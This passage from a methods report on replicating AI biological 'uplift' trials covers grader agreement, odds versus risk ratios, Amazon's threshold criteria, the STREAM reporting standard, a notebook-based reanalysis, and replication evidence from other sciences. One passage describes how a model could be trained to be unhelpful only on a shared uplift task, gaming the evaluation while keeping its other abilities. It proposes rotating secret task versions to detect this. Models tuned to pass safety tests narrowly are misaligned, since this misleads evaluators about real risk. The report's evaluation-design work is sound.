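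Graders also disagree with one another, and the raw rate of agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two experts each pass or fail 100 plans, and each fails 90. If they agree on 90 of the plans, that sounds excellent. But two people who failed 90 percent of plans at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

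kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

That is only moderate agreement. Since most plans in uplift trials fail, the adjustment matters here more than in many other fields.

### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

In the Active Site trial, 6.6 percent of the control group completed the core tasks. Doubling that rate would have added 6.6 percentage points. In cell culture, 55.3 percent of the control group succeeded, so no model could have doubled the rate. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.81 times the control group's.

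| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, if AI doubled success | 6.6% | 13.2% | 2.0 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Cell culture, as measured | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, as measured | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, as measured | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |

In the first two rows, a doubling on the core tasks would have the higher ratio, but it would add 66 successes per thousand people, compared with 135 for the measured gain in cell culture. The order of the last two rows, both from the written tests, also depends on the scale. The paper calls the gap on the pathogen test larger, which is true in points but not as a ratio.

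The results section of that paper also shows that its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and a little over 17 percent with it, so people with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. Converted to a ratio of accuracies, the confidence interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps Active Site's, which ends at 2.62. Gupta and colleagues already confuse the two measures in their comparison of earlier trials, where they list the 4.16 as an accuracy gain alongside Anthropic's 2.53, which is a ratio of scores.

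Ratios of scores also depend on how many easy marks a test includes. If one group averages 25 marks and the other 10, the ratio is 2.5. Adding ten easy marks that everyone gets lowers it to 1.75, although nobody's ability has changed. For pass-or-fail tasks, teams can avoid most of this problem by publishing the number of participants and successes in each group, so that anyone can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

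### Amazon's threshold criteria

Amazon's Threshold Exceedance Criteria, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, are the most complete attempt to fix these choices in advance. The criteria specify who may take part, what the scenario must cover, and how much better the plans must be before the organizers declare material uplift. Other teams may change the scenario or its scope, as long as they state their choices before they begin.

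Of the trial's 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. In a six-hour session, 90 of them wrote plans without the model, and 49 wrote plans with it. The next day, 45 of the 90 came back for four hours to revise their plans using the model. Participants knew the model only by a false name, so they could not tell whose it was.

To measure generative uplift, Gupta and colleagues compared the 49 plans written with the model against the 90 written without it. For revisionist uplift, they compared the 45 revised plans with the same people's first drafts. This second comparison has a design error, because the revised plans had four more hours of work as well as the model, and no group spent those hours revising without AI. Part of any improvement could come from the extra time, and an exact rerun would repeat the bias. The bias would inflate measured uplift, so it cannot explain a negative result.

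Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. Experts in terrorism, intelligence or policing estimated the chances that the authorities would intervene and that the non-scientific steps would work. Both panels also judged the plan as a whole. A gain on any one of these measures counted as material uplift if it passed the tests of significance and size in both comparisons.

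Gupta and colleagues made their significance test strict by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent cut-off by the number of comparisons. They do not state that number. If they graded five stages of each biology plan, there were 29 measures, and correcting for all of them would require a p-value below about 0.0017. Comparing 49 plans with 90, the trial would then have had an 80 percent chance of detecting generative uplift on a given measure only if the effect was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

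Two technical and two operational graders scored each plan without knowing whether AI had been used. If two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage scale, an extra expert also scored the plan, and that score was averaged with the others. This rule catches only large disagreements, so one grader could give a plan a 40 percent chance of success and another 69 percent without triggering it.

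Amazon found no material uplift in biology, where the model's effect was the smallest of the four weapon types. On the secondary criteria, experts rated 19 percent of the model's help as equal to or better than expert instruction, above the 10 percent threshold. But they put the average chance that a plan would lead to the use of a weapon at 7 percent, below the 26 percent threshold, which Gupta and colleagues based on how often known plots had got that far.

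The 7 percent is the technical experts' average. The operational experts' average for the same chance was 25 percent, and Amazon's rule uses the lower of the two. For the chance of mass casualties, the technical experts averaged 2.6 percent and the operational experts 19.6 percent, on either side of a 4 percent threshold. Both gaps, of 18 and 17 points, exceed the 10 points that count as material uplift on a percentage scale. This disagreement need not bias comparisons within one trial, since both kinds of expert score every plan. But if two trials used different kinds of experts, it could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

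Gupta and colleagues report significance but no confidence intervals or overall measure of grader agreement, so readers cannot tell how large a biological uplift the data rule out. They also give two versions of the final rule. In one, the test of material uplift decides the outcome, and in the other, a model must exceed every capability criterion. The biology results fall short under either version, but a team replicating the study would have to ask which one to use.

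### What practitioners would share

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had approached. Six of the studies the interviewees discussed were in biology, and the median study had 110 participants. The interviewees repeatedly faced the same obstacles and often had to devise their own workarounds.

One proposal is for several organizations to contribute to a shared library of tasks, so that no single team has to pay for all the design and testing. An interviewee expected "huge economies of scale" from this. Before a trial, its organizers would ask subject experts and the officials who might use the results how closely each task resembled the real concern. They would also record what various outcomes would imply, which would make it harder to dismiss a task as unrealistic once the results were in.

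The practitioners also want conventions for control groups. Organizers would state which tools the AI is meant to replace and, where possible, use a standard bundle of tools for a given setting, such as academic research. The practitioners suggest handling differences in participants' AI skill by measuring it during recruitment, balancing the groups, offering training, or adjusting for it afterwards.

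These suggestions come from experience, and Paskov and colleagues leave testing them to future work. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, although developers would have to accept any convention that applied to unreleased models.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to help outsiders judge the safety tests in developers' model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover, among other things, the threat a test relates to, how graders worked and how much they agreed, the exact model version, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A report gets full, half or no credit for each criterion. Developers can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if they show the details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

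STREAM applies to question-and-answer tests of models. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice, such as defining "novice" and reporting any training in AI. The standard also rates only the description of a test, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it thoroughly.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria for one or more tests, and fully met eight of those. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and specifying exactly what results would have led to a different conclusion. For any single test, the o3 report met at most 11 of 20 applicable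 criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM. The reports came out before the standard did, so the review shows what developers reported in spring 2025 without being prompted by it.

Their best example concerns the Virology Capabilities Test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an early version of the test and asked the models to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended that models identify every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. If a change of answer format can hide a nine-point gain on a written test, teams using the "same" task in two uplift trials need to compare their instructions line by line.

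### A common core, and the risk of training to the test

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry for an international network of government evaluators, sets a short minimum. Evaluators should disclose a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It says little about human participants. With the practitioners' proposals and remedies for the problems above, a common core for uplift trials might look like this:

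| | Every team would share | Each team would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A questionnaire on coursework, laboratory work and AI use, and a short reasoning test | Whom to recruit |
| Control condition | One group with an agreed list of blocked tools, and a count of admitted AI use | Any further groups, such as one with a rival's model |
| Task | One short, harmless task with an instrument reading | All other tasks |
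| Grading | A set of sample plans for every panel to score, and a measure of agreement | The scoring guide and the experts |
| Model | The exact version and the safeguards in place | Which model to test |
| Results | Participants and successes in each group, or the average and spread of scores | The main analysis |

A task shared by all teams would help them find out why their results differ. If two teams find similar uplift on it but very different uplift on their own tasks, the tasks are the likely cause. If they already differ on the shared task, they should look first at the participants, control groups and models. Having each grading panel score the same sample plans would show whether some panels grade more generously. A panel that scores the samples 18 points higher than another panel will probably score new plans higher too. The samples could describe a harmless project, so teams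 would not have to exchange attack plans.

The main objection to using the same task in every study is that developers may train their models for it. ISED warns that overly rigid standards encourage gaming. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a low score is more convenient for them in an uplift trial. A developer could make its model unhelpful with the shared task without changing its other abilities.

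This can happen without bad faith. After its first round of testing, Amazon trained the model on data aimed at the kinds of help that had caused concern, and the retest found no uplift above the thresholds. If the retest used the same scenario, it could not show whether the model had become less helpful with radiological weapons in general or only with that scenario.

For benchmarks, ISED recommends keeping a large share of the questions secret and suggests that impartial third parties hold them. An outside body could likewise keep several versions of the shared task and release a new one for each round. Teams could then detect narrow training by testing a model on an old version and a new one, because the model would be noticeably less helpful with the version its developer had already seen. Teams could also agree never to base a release decision on the shared task alone, so that developers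 would gain less by training for it.

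## What an exact rerun, a reanalysis and a new design can each detect

Two teams could use the same task, block the same tools, and both be wrong. A trial can mislead in at least six ways, and the right check depends on which one a team suspects.

### Six kinds of error

Chance is the most familiar reason a study's result can be misleading. About 6 percent of participants in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky people can substantially change such a result. An exact rerun tests for this well because it uses new participants, who are unlikely to be lucky in the same way. A reanalysis can show how uncertain the result is but can do little to reduce the uncertainty.

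Faulty execution means the organizers did not do what they planned. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes written tests in which one task's instructions were missing a section. A second team with the complete instructions might well get a different result.

Data are miscoded when the rule for turning a notebook or recording into a number loses something important. An exact rerun repeats the error because it applies the same rule to new records. A reanalysis can catch the error if the first team kept the original notebooks and recordings.

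The choice of statistical test can change a result even when the data are not in dispute. Hong and colleagues first registered a z-test, then switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew which group had done better. The switch was reasonable because the z-test is unreliable when very few people succeed, as on the core tasks. But in cell culture, 95 of the 153 participants succeeded. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059 there, while the z-test in its simplest form gives about 0.042, so the switch moved the result across the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. A reanalyst can find this with a calculator, but an exact rerun would miss it because it would use Fisher's test again.

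A design error may have affected the virus production results in the Active Site trial. Participants could attempt that task only after succeeding at cell culture, which people with AI tended to finish sooner. Part of the AI group's lead in virus production may come from more of its members reaching the task and having longer to attempt it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such effects from the help the models gave.

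A trial may also recruit the wrong population. The Active Site participants who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general population's mean, and people with higher scores did better at cell culture. A rerun that advertised at the same Boston universities would probably attract similar people. A new study would have to recruit more people with average scores to find out how much AI helps them.

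| Error | Exact rerun | Reanalysis | Independently designed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Detects it, if large enough | Measures the uncertainty only | Detects it, but a new result may also reflect the new design |
| Faulty execution | Usually detects it | Detects it if the slip left a trace | May give a different result without showing why |
| Miscoded data | Repeats it | Detects it if the originals survive | May give a different result without showing why |
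| Analysis choices | Repeats them | Detects them | Detects them if the new team analyses its data differently |
| Design error | Repeats it | May spot it, can seldom correct it | Detects it if the new design does not share it |
| Wrong population | Repeats it | Can compare subgroups only | Detects it if the new team recruits differently |

The psychologist Stefan Schmidt gives a similar list in *Shall We Really Do It Again?* (2009), with five purposes of replication: to guard against chance, flaws in the experiment, and fraud; to extend a result to other populations; and to test the hypothesis behind the original experiment. Repeating the procedure is a good way to detect chance results or invented data, but a much weaker test of the hypothesis, because the original result might depend on some quirk of the procedure.

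### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Many people read the Active Site result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough. Better models could help a lot if the barrier is bad advice, but may help little if it is manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, set out to find which explanation fitted the records better.

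The team looked at a step in the molecular cloning task that requires no manual skill. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to decide which of 17 available pieces of DNA to join, and how. The team chose this step because later success depended on it, because they expected a model with enough context to get it right, and because participants had recorded what they used in their notebooks.

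In the original trial, Hong and colleagues had coded this step by the materials people requested. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right pieces. Only 12 people went on to make both correct DNA constructs. On these figures, 44 people had the right materials but failed at the lab work, so manual skill looks like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Someone who doesn't know which pieces are needed can still get the right ones by requesting everything available. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the notebooks to find out which pieces and method each person had used in their last attempt.

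| AI group | Original coding | Coding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and a workable method | Not coded | 29 |
| Made both correct constructs | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Success at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about twice the rate under the original coding. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 26 to 59 percent, because the sample was 29 people.

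The recoding changes the explanation for the failures but not the trial's main result, because it does not change who succeeded. A wrong choice in a notebook does not by itself show that a model recommended it, but the team also read the chat transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got sequences and materials wrong, but their coding made it look as though only four of the 60 people had gone wrong at this step.

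Under the new explanation, the original result is also a poorer guide to current models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better, and they conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Anyone who had blamed the failures on participants' poor manual skill would have expected the original result to stay valid for longer.

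The team says it is impossible to know whether the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method would have failed at the bench anyway. If all 31 would have failed even with the right choices, the bench success rate among the 60 would be 20 percent, or 12 people. If they would have done as well as the other 29, about 25 people would have succeeded. The true number is probably between the two, since people who chose their materials carefully may also have worked more carefully.

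Coding only the last attempt can misclassify why a participant failed. Someone who began with the right pieces, failed at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones counts as having chosen badly, although a lack of manual skill stopped them first. If many participants did this, 29 is too low and 41 percent is too high. Another team could check this by coding first attempts as well.

The recoded figures also describe only people with AI, so they cannot measure uplift. In the control group, 14 people made both constructs. If that group's notebooks showed that 34 people had made workable choices, the success rate at the bench among people with workable choices would be 41 percent in both groups, and the AI group would have been slightly worse at choosing. If only 20 had made workable choices, the AI group would have been better at choosing and worse at the bench.

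The original coding affects other results too. Hong and colleagues compared the groups at 22 steps, one of which was requesting the correct materials for cloning, and they included that step in their statistical model of how far people progressed. Anyone can satisfy the coding rule by ordering everything, so if one group ordered more freely than the other, the rule could hide a real difference or create a false one.

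The reanalysis found this problem without a new trial. An exact rerun would have used the same coding rule and probably produced another misleadingly high count. A new design with a different task might not have had a comparable step. Rerunning the public analysis code on the coded outcomes would also have reproduced the 56. The reanalysis required the notebooks, which an outsider would have had to request because the paper's data availability statement lists only the registration documents.

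The reanalysis saved a lot of effort. According to METR, the original trial took four people more than a year. The reanalysis needed no laboratory, volunteers or new agreement with three AI developers to supply old models.

Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners see the unusually rich logs from uplift trials as an opportunity for audits of this kind. But a reanalyst cannot recover what the first team never recorded. Hong and colleagues could not export the files that participants uploaded to Claude, so their finding that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, and some of those participants may have uploaded images to Claude.

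### Why four designs can beat four reruns

Careful record-keeping and repetition cannot correct a biased protocol. *Robust Research Needs Many Lines of Evidence* (Munafò and Davey Smith, 2018) therefore recommends triangulation, which means studying one question with several methods that have different weaknesses.

Paskov and colleagues similarly conclude that no uplift trial design avoids every problem, so they want policy decisions to rest on several studies with complementary designs. A long, realistic trial gives the control group more chances to use AI secretly or pick up tips from the other group, while a short, tightly controlled one avoids much of this but may not resemble real use.

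A simple model shows how much variety can help. Suppose that each trial's result, on a logarithmic scale, is the true effect plus two errors:

log of measured ratio = log of true ratio + design error + sampling error

Suppose, for illustration, that design errors and sampling errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3. A design error of 0.4 would multiply the measured ratio by about 1.5, and one of −0.4 would divide it by the same amount. The variances of the two errors add, so the total error in a single trial has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

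If teams run the same design four times and average the results, the sampling errors partly cancel. The design error is the same every time, so it doesn't shrink:

error of four exact reruns = √(0.4² + 0.3²/4) = 0.43

If they run four designs with independent errors, both kinds of error partly cancel:

error of four designs = √((0.4² + 0.3²)/4) = 0.25

If the true risk ratio is 2.0, the average of four exact reruns would fall between about 0.9 and 4.6 in 95 percent of cases, a range that includes no effect. The average of four independent designs would fall between 1.2 and 3.3. Two independent designs would reduce the error to 0.35, whereas a thousand exact reruns would still leave an error of 0.4.

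Varying the design helps less when most of the error comes from sampling. So few people finished the core tasks at Active Site that the sampling error on that endpoint was about 0.6. At that value, four exact reruns would have an error of 0.50 and four different designs an error of 0.36. This is a reduction of 28 percent, compared with 41 percent in the first example.

It also helps less when the designs share assumptions. If the design errors of any two trials have a correlation of ρ, the average of k designs has this error:

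√(0.4² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) + 0.3²/k)

When ρ is 0, this is the formula for independent designs, and when ρ is 1, it is the formula for exact reruns.

| Correlation between design errors | Error with four designs | Error with unlimited designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of designs can match four independent ones.

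Nobody has measured this correlation for uplift trials, but it is unlikely to be zero. Participants usually know whether they have access to AI, use it through an ordinary chat window, and have less at stake than a real attacker. If these conditions make people use AI half-heartedly, each trial will understate uplift, and so will their average.

The trials also share people, even though one is a bench trial with students and the other is a very different set of written tests. Hong and colleagues thank three of the Zhang paper's co-authors for help with design and operations. They also thank Scale AI, where Zhang and Knight work, for help with running the trial. This is not improper, but people who help with both trials can bring the same blind spots to both.

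A second team that wants its errors to be independent of the first team's could list the first trial's assumptions and change some of them. It could even choose a bias in the opposite direction. If the first trial used people with little practice with AI, which probably lowers uplift, the second could recruit enthusiasts who use it all day. If both trials found a small effect, critics could no longer attribute it to lack of practice.

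The model is also limited because it assumes that all the trials measure the same effect. Uplift may differ between a biologist writing a plan and a student at a bench, in which case an average of the two would not be accurate for either.

### When two designs disagree

Disagreements between results are harder to diagnose when the designs differ. With the errors in the example, two independent designs would give ratios at least a factor of two apart about a third of the time, even if both teams did exactly what they had planned. It would be impossible to tell from the gap alone which design was at fault.

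Differences in participants, time limits or grading could explain the gap between the written tests and the Active Site trial. The reanalysis undermines another explanation, that chatbots can supply knowledge but not manual skill, because 31 of the 60 people who requested cloning materials had gone wrong on a choice they could make at a desk.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, materials and people. When a prediction fails, logic alone is not enough to determine which of these is wrong. An exact rerun keeps most of the assumptions the same, so a different result has fewer possible explanations than it would under a new design, which changes many of them at once.

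A conceptual replication tests an earlier claim with a different method. Harold Pashler and Christine Harris argue in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* (2012) that a failed one rarely damages the original claim in psychology, because the researchers blame their own changes to the method and don't publish. When the new version works, they publish it as support. If 40 teams each try a variation on an effect that does not exist, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about two will appear to find it, and readers may see only those two results.

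In uplift research, people have motives to explain away results in both directions. A developer that found no uplift could dismiss a new trial that found some by arguing that the tasks were too easy or the control group too restricted. A critic of the developer could dismiss a negative result by arguing that the participants were lazy or badly trained. Either objection might be correct, so both are hard to refute afterwards. If the new trial were an exact rerun, the developer would find it awkward to attack a protocol it had used itself.

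Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington suggest a partial remedy in *What Is Replication?* (2020). They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim. Using similar procedures is not enough, and no two studies have identical procedures. A new design therefore does not qualify if everyone would dismiss a negative result from it. It could qualify if, say, both teams agreed beforehand that a ratio below 1.2 in a sufficiently large trial would count against the claim that AI doubles success.

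Such an agreement can establish that the first claim is doubtful, but not why. To help find the reason, the teams could run two designs twice each instead of four designs once. In the example with independent design errors, this raises the error of the average from 0.25 to 0.32, but it lets the teams compare runs of the same design. If those runs agree closely while the two designs differ, the designs are the likely cause. If runs of the same design differ as much as the two designs do, the teams should suspect chance or faulty execution.

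### Changed and retired models

An exact rerun also needs the original AI model, which a second team may be unable to get. Paskov and colleagues point out that the treatment also includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the safety filters and any attached tools. A provider can change any of these without telling the researchers. The interviewee who saw a model begin to refuse more often during preparations for a cybersecurity trial could not get the earlier version back.

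A change to the product during a trial does the most damage when it reaches some participants before others, because people in the same group then receive different treatments. If everyone switches at once, the comparison with the control group can still be fair. But the trial measures the effect of a changing product over a particular period, and a second team would have to reproduce the changes too.

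In the Active Site study, GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025, six weeks after the start, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. An exact rerun would need to introduce both on the same schedule. That schedule is slightly uncertain, because a caption in the paper by Hong and colleagues puts GPT-5's arrival in week five. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42 percent of the AI group's usage, Google's for 33 percent and Anthropic's for 26 percent. If any of the three companies declined to take part, the rerun would test a noticeably different treatment.

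If a developer has retired the original model and the second team uses its successor, a difference in results could mean that the first trial was wrong or that the new model is better or worse. Researchers can test a new model on a written benchmark in an afternoon, but an uplift trial needs a new group of volunteers for every model. One of the practitioners complained about this, imagining a reviewer who asks the team to try another model.

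Freezing model versions would remove this ambiguity. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to keep a version fixed for the length of a trial, label its configuration exactly, and give researchers access through a secure environment, which would not require releasing the model to the public. A useful frozen copy would include the system prompt, filter settings and tools, since changing any of them could alter the help participants get.

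The second team would also want evidence that it had received the same copy of the model. A developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files at the time of the first trial and let a third party check it later. Both teams could put the same harmless questions to the model many times and compare its error rates. Asking it to choose the DNA pieces in the cloning task might work well, because mid-2025 models often got this wrong.

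A frozen model could also help researchers compare old and new trials. A new team could give one group the frozen model, another the current model, and a third only the internet. If the frozen model produced about the same uplift as in the original trial, the team could be more confident that any extra uplift with the current model came from the model. Without the frozen-model group, the team couldn't rule out that its recruits or methods had caused the extra uplift.

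Users and the internet can change even when the model is frozen. One practitioner expected even the same group of people to perform differently six months later, because they would know more about using language models. A second team can at least measure its volunteers' experience with AI and adjust for it.

The best reason to spend a year rerunning a study of an obsolete model is to learn whether the protocol gives stable results, since developers may use it on the next model. For a trial as slow as Active Site's, though, it makes sense to look through the notebooks first.

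## Evidence from multi-team experiments in other sciences

Nobody seems to have given the same uplift question to a dozen teams and compared their answers, but psychologists, economists and biologists have done this with questions in their own fields. Their projects measure how much a result depends on who designs the study, where it takes place and who analyses the data.

### Many designs for one question

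In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy and colleagues (2020) had fifteen research teams design studies to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgments, negotiation and implicit cognition. Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to different versions of each study, so differences between participants could not explain differences in the results. For four of the five hypotheses, some teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in one direction and other teams' materials produced significant effects in the opposite direction.

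In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition changes how morally people behave. They received 95 designs for experiments on this question, picked 50 at random, and ran the 45 whose teams delivered working software. About 400 people took part in each experiment, 18,123 in all.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.09 standard deviations. But the true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17, about 1.6 times the typical sampling error of one design. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, no matter how many people took part. In the data, seven designs showed a significant harmful effect, two showed a significant beneficial one, and 36 showed no significant effect.

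The teams had anonymously rated the quality of one another's designs before the experiments, and the ratings explained almost none of the variation. The evidence of disagreement was somewhat weaker in the better-rated half, so quality may still matter a little.

Based on this project's figures, running one design four times would reduce the error in the estimated average effect by only 12 percent, while running four different designs would halve it. The variance model for uplift trials, which used invented errors of 0.4 and 0.3, gave almost the same result.

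These findings apply best to broad questions, such as whether AI helps novices with biology. One team could reasonably test that with written questions and another with eight weeks of lab work, just as the 45 teams had different ideas of what competition and morality are. Teams would have less room to differ on a narrower question, such as whether one model helps beginners keep cells alive, so their results would probably vary less.

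Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, put this kind of variation on a common scale. Their heterogeneity factor, H, is the number by which one should multiply a study's standard error to allow for differences in the true effect between populations, designs or analyses:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the sampling error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If H is 1, there is no extra uncertainty, and if it is 2, the real uncertainty is twice what the study reports.

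| What differed between studies | Estimates | Papers | Median H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 13 | 1.08 |
| Design | 11 | 2 | 3.36 |
| Analysis | 5 | 3 | 4.08 |

The figure for design adds no new evidence, because ten of the eleven estimates come from the project by Landy and colleagues and the other from Huber and colleagues. H also depends on sample size, since the same variation is larger relative to the small sampling error of a large study. τ allows a fairer comparison with uplift trials, and its median across designs was 0.23 standard deviations. If uplift trials varied that much, a trial the size of Active Site's would have an H of about 1.7. A trial with ten people per group would have an H of only 1.1, because sampling error would be larger than the differences between designs. A second team checking a very small trial should therefore focus first on recruiting more people.

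Even moderate variation makes a single positive result much less trustworthy as a general claim. Holzmeister and colleagues assume that 30 percent of tested hypotheses are true and that studies have 90 percent power. They calculate that a significant result is then right 88.5 percent of the time if H is 1, but only 49.2 percent if H is 2.

### The same protocol at many sites

Many Labs 2, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2018, repeated 28 psychology findings with fixed protocols, using 125 samples of people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings produced a significant effect in the original direction. The size of the effect depended much more on the finding than on where researchers tested it.

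The 70 population estimates that Holzmeister and colleagues collected come from projects of this kind, including the first four Many Labs projects. For 19 of the 70 estimates, results varied between sites no more than expected by chance, and only four had an H above 2. The median spread between sites was 0.06 standard deviations, about a quarter of the spread between designs.

If sites using the same protocol usually get similar results, exact reruns are a promising test for flukes, because a clear failure to repeat a finding is informative. Agreement is less informative, since the sites would share any design error.

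Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), however, reply in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any estimate like the low figure for populations, a factor of 1.08, depends on which populations the researchers sampled. Uplift trials have recruited both students new to lab work and biologists with doctorates. Rerunning a student trial in another city would probably give a similar answer, but the 1.08 figure does not justify applying a result from students to biologists.

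In Many Labs 5 (2020), Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested the common complaint that an unwelcome replication result came from the second team doing the study badly. They took ten earlier replications whose protocols the original authors had not endorsed, revised the protocols through formal peer review, and ran both versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the unrevised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

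Expert review did very little to recover the original effects. But most of these effects may have been close to zero all along, in which case no revision could have recovered them. Review might matter more for an uplift trial, where a second team could easily obscure a real effect by leaving a gap in the blocking software or briefing participants poorly. The result does suggest that a developer should have to specify what is wrong with a rerun, preferably before seeing the outcome.

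### Repeating laboratory experiments

A psychology protocol can often be a computer script, whereas a wet-lab trial depends on equipment, supplies and staff. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology is therefore a better guide than psychology replications to the difficulties of repeating a wet-lab trial. From 2013 to 2020, its teams tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50.

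Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that none of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to follow without help. For 32 percent of the experiments, the original authors gave no help or didn't reply. One group agreed to share a material, but the two sides still hadn't signed a transfer agreement after more than a year, so the replication team made the material itself.

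Peer review did not solve these problems either. Of the 76 experiments that the teams started, 51 needed changes to protocols that reviewers had already approved, and the teams could make those changes in full for only 21. Reviewers also changed their standards after seeing results. In one case, they accepted different cell lines beforehand, then suggested that this difference might explain why the experiment failed to replicate.

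Uplift trials have an advantage here because the laboratory task is usually routine and participants are supposed to work out how to do it themselves. A second team is more likely to miss details about what staff told participants, which websites they blocked, and how they handled questions. These details are easy to record, but a short account in a system card omits nearly all of them.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found that the median positive effect across the 50 completed experiments was 85 percent smaller in the replications than in the original studies. They also applied five yes-or-no tests of replication success to 112 of the effects. Of the 97 positive effects, 40 percent passed at least three tests, compared with 80 percent of the 15 null effects.

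A small rerun of a trial that found no uplift will usually find no significant uplift either, whether or not the model helps, so agreement between the two does not show that null results are more reliable. Positive effects may not shrink in replications of uplift trials as they do in other sciences, because academic scientists gain from publishing large effects, while a developer may prefer to find a small one.

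The same paper describes the closest precedent for confidential replication. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to repeat promising published research and reported success rates of 25 and 11 percent. For proprietary reasons, they released very little about the studies that failed to replicate, their methods, or the obstacles they met. Outsiders could not tell why the replications failed or whether the companies had done them well. The same could happen if AI developers checked one another's trials in private and published only how many results held up.

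The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative used procedures that would suit a confidential programme better. Its organizers assigned each of 60 biomedical experiments to three laboratories and gave them the protocol without the original paper or its result. The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the results then excluded 53 replications as invalid because of problems such as departures from the protocol, too few samples or poor documentation.

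Between 20 and 44 percent of the remaining experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The laboratories' results differed somewhat less from one another than from the original result, which suggests a problem with some of the original experiments, such as selective publication. But laboratories working from the same original description often disagreed. After releasing a first version of the results, the organizers found errors in how they had compiled the data and had to revise 26 replications.

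Uplift studies could easily copy both forms of blinding. A second team can repeat the first team's trial without knowing its result, and the secrecy around these trials might even make that result easier to withhold. An independent panel could judge from the session logs whether the rerun was close enough to the original, before learning which group had done better.

### When standardization makes results less general

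An experiment on mice in the 1990s suggested that standardization has limits. Scientists who want a rerun to match the original usually try to keep everything the same. *Reproducible preclinical research* (Karp, 2018) sets out the traditional argument that standardization removes noise, makes real effects easier to detect, and helps others repeat the work.

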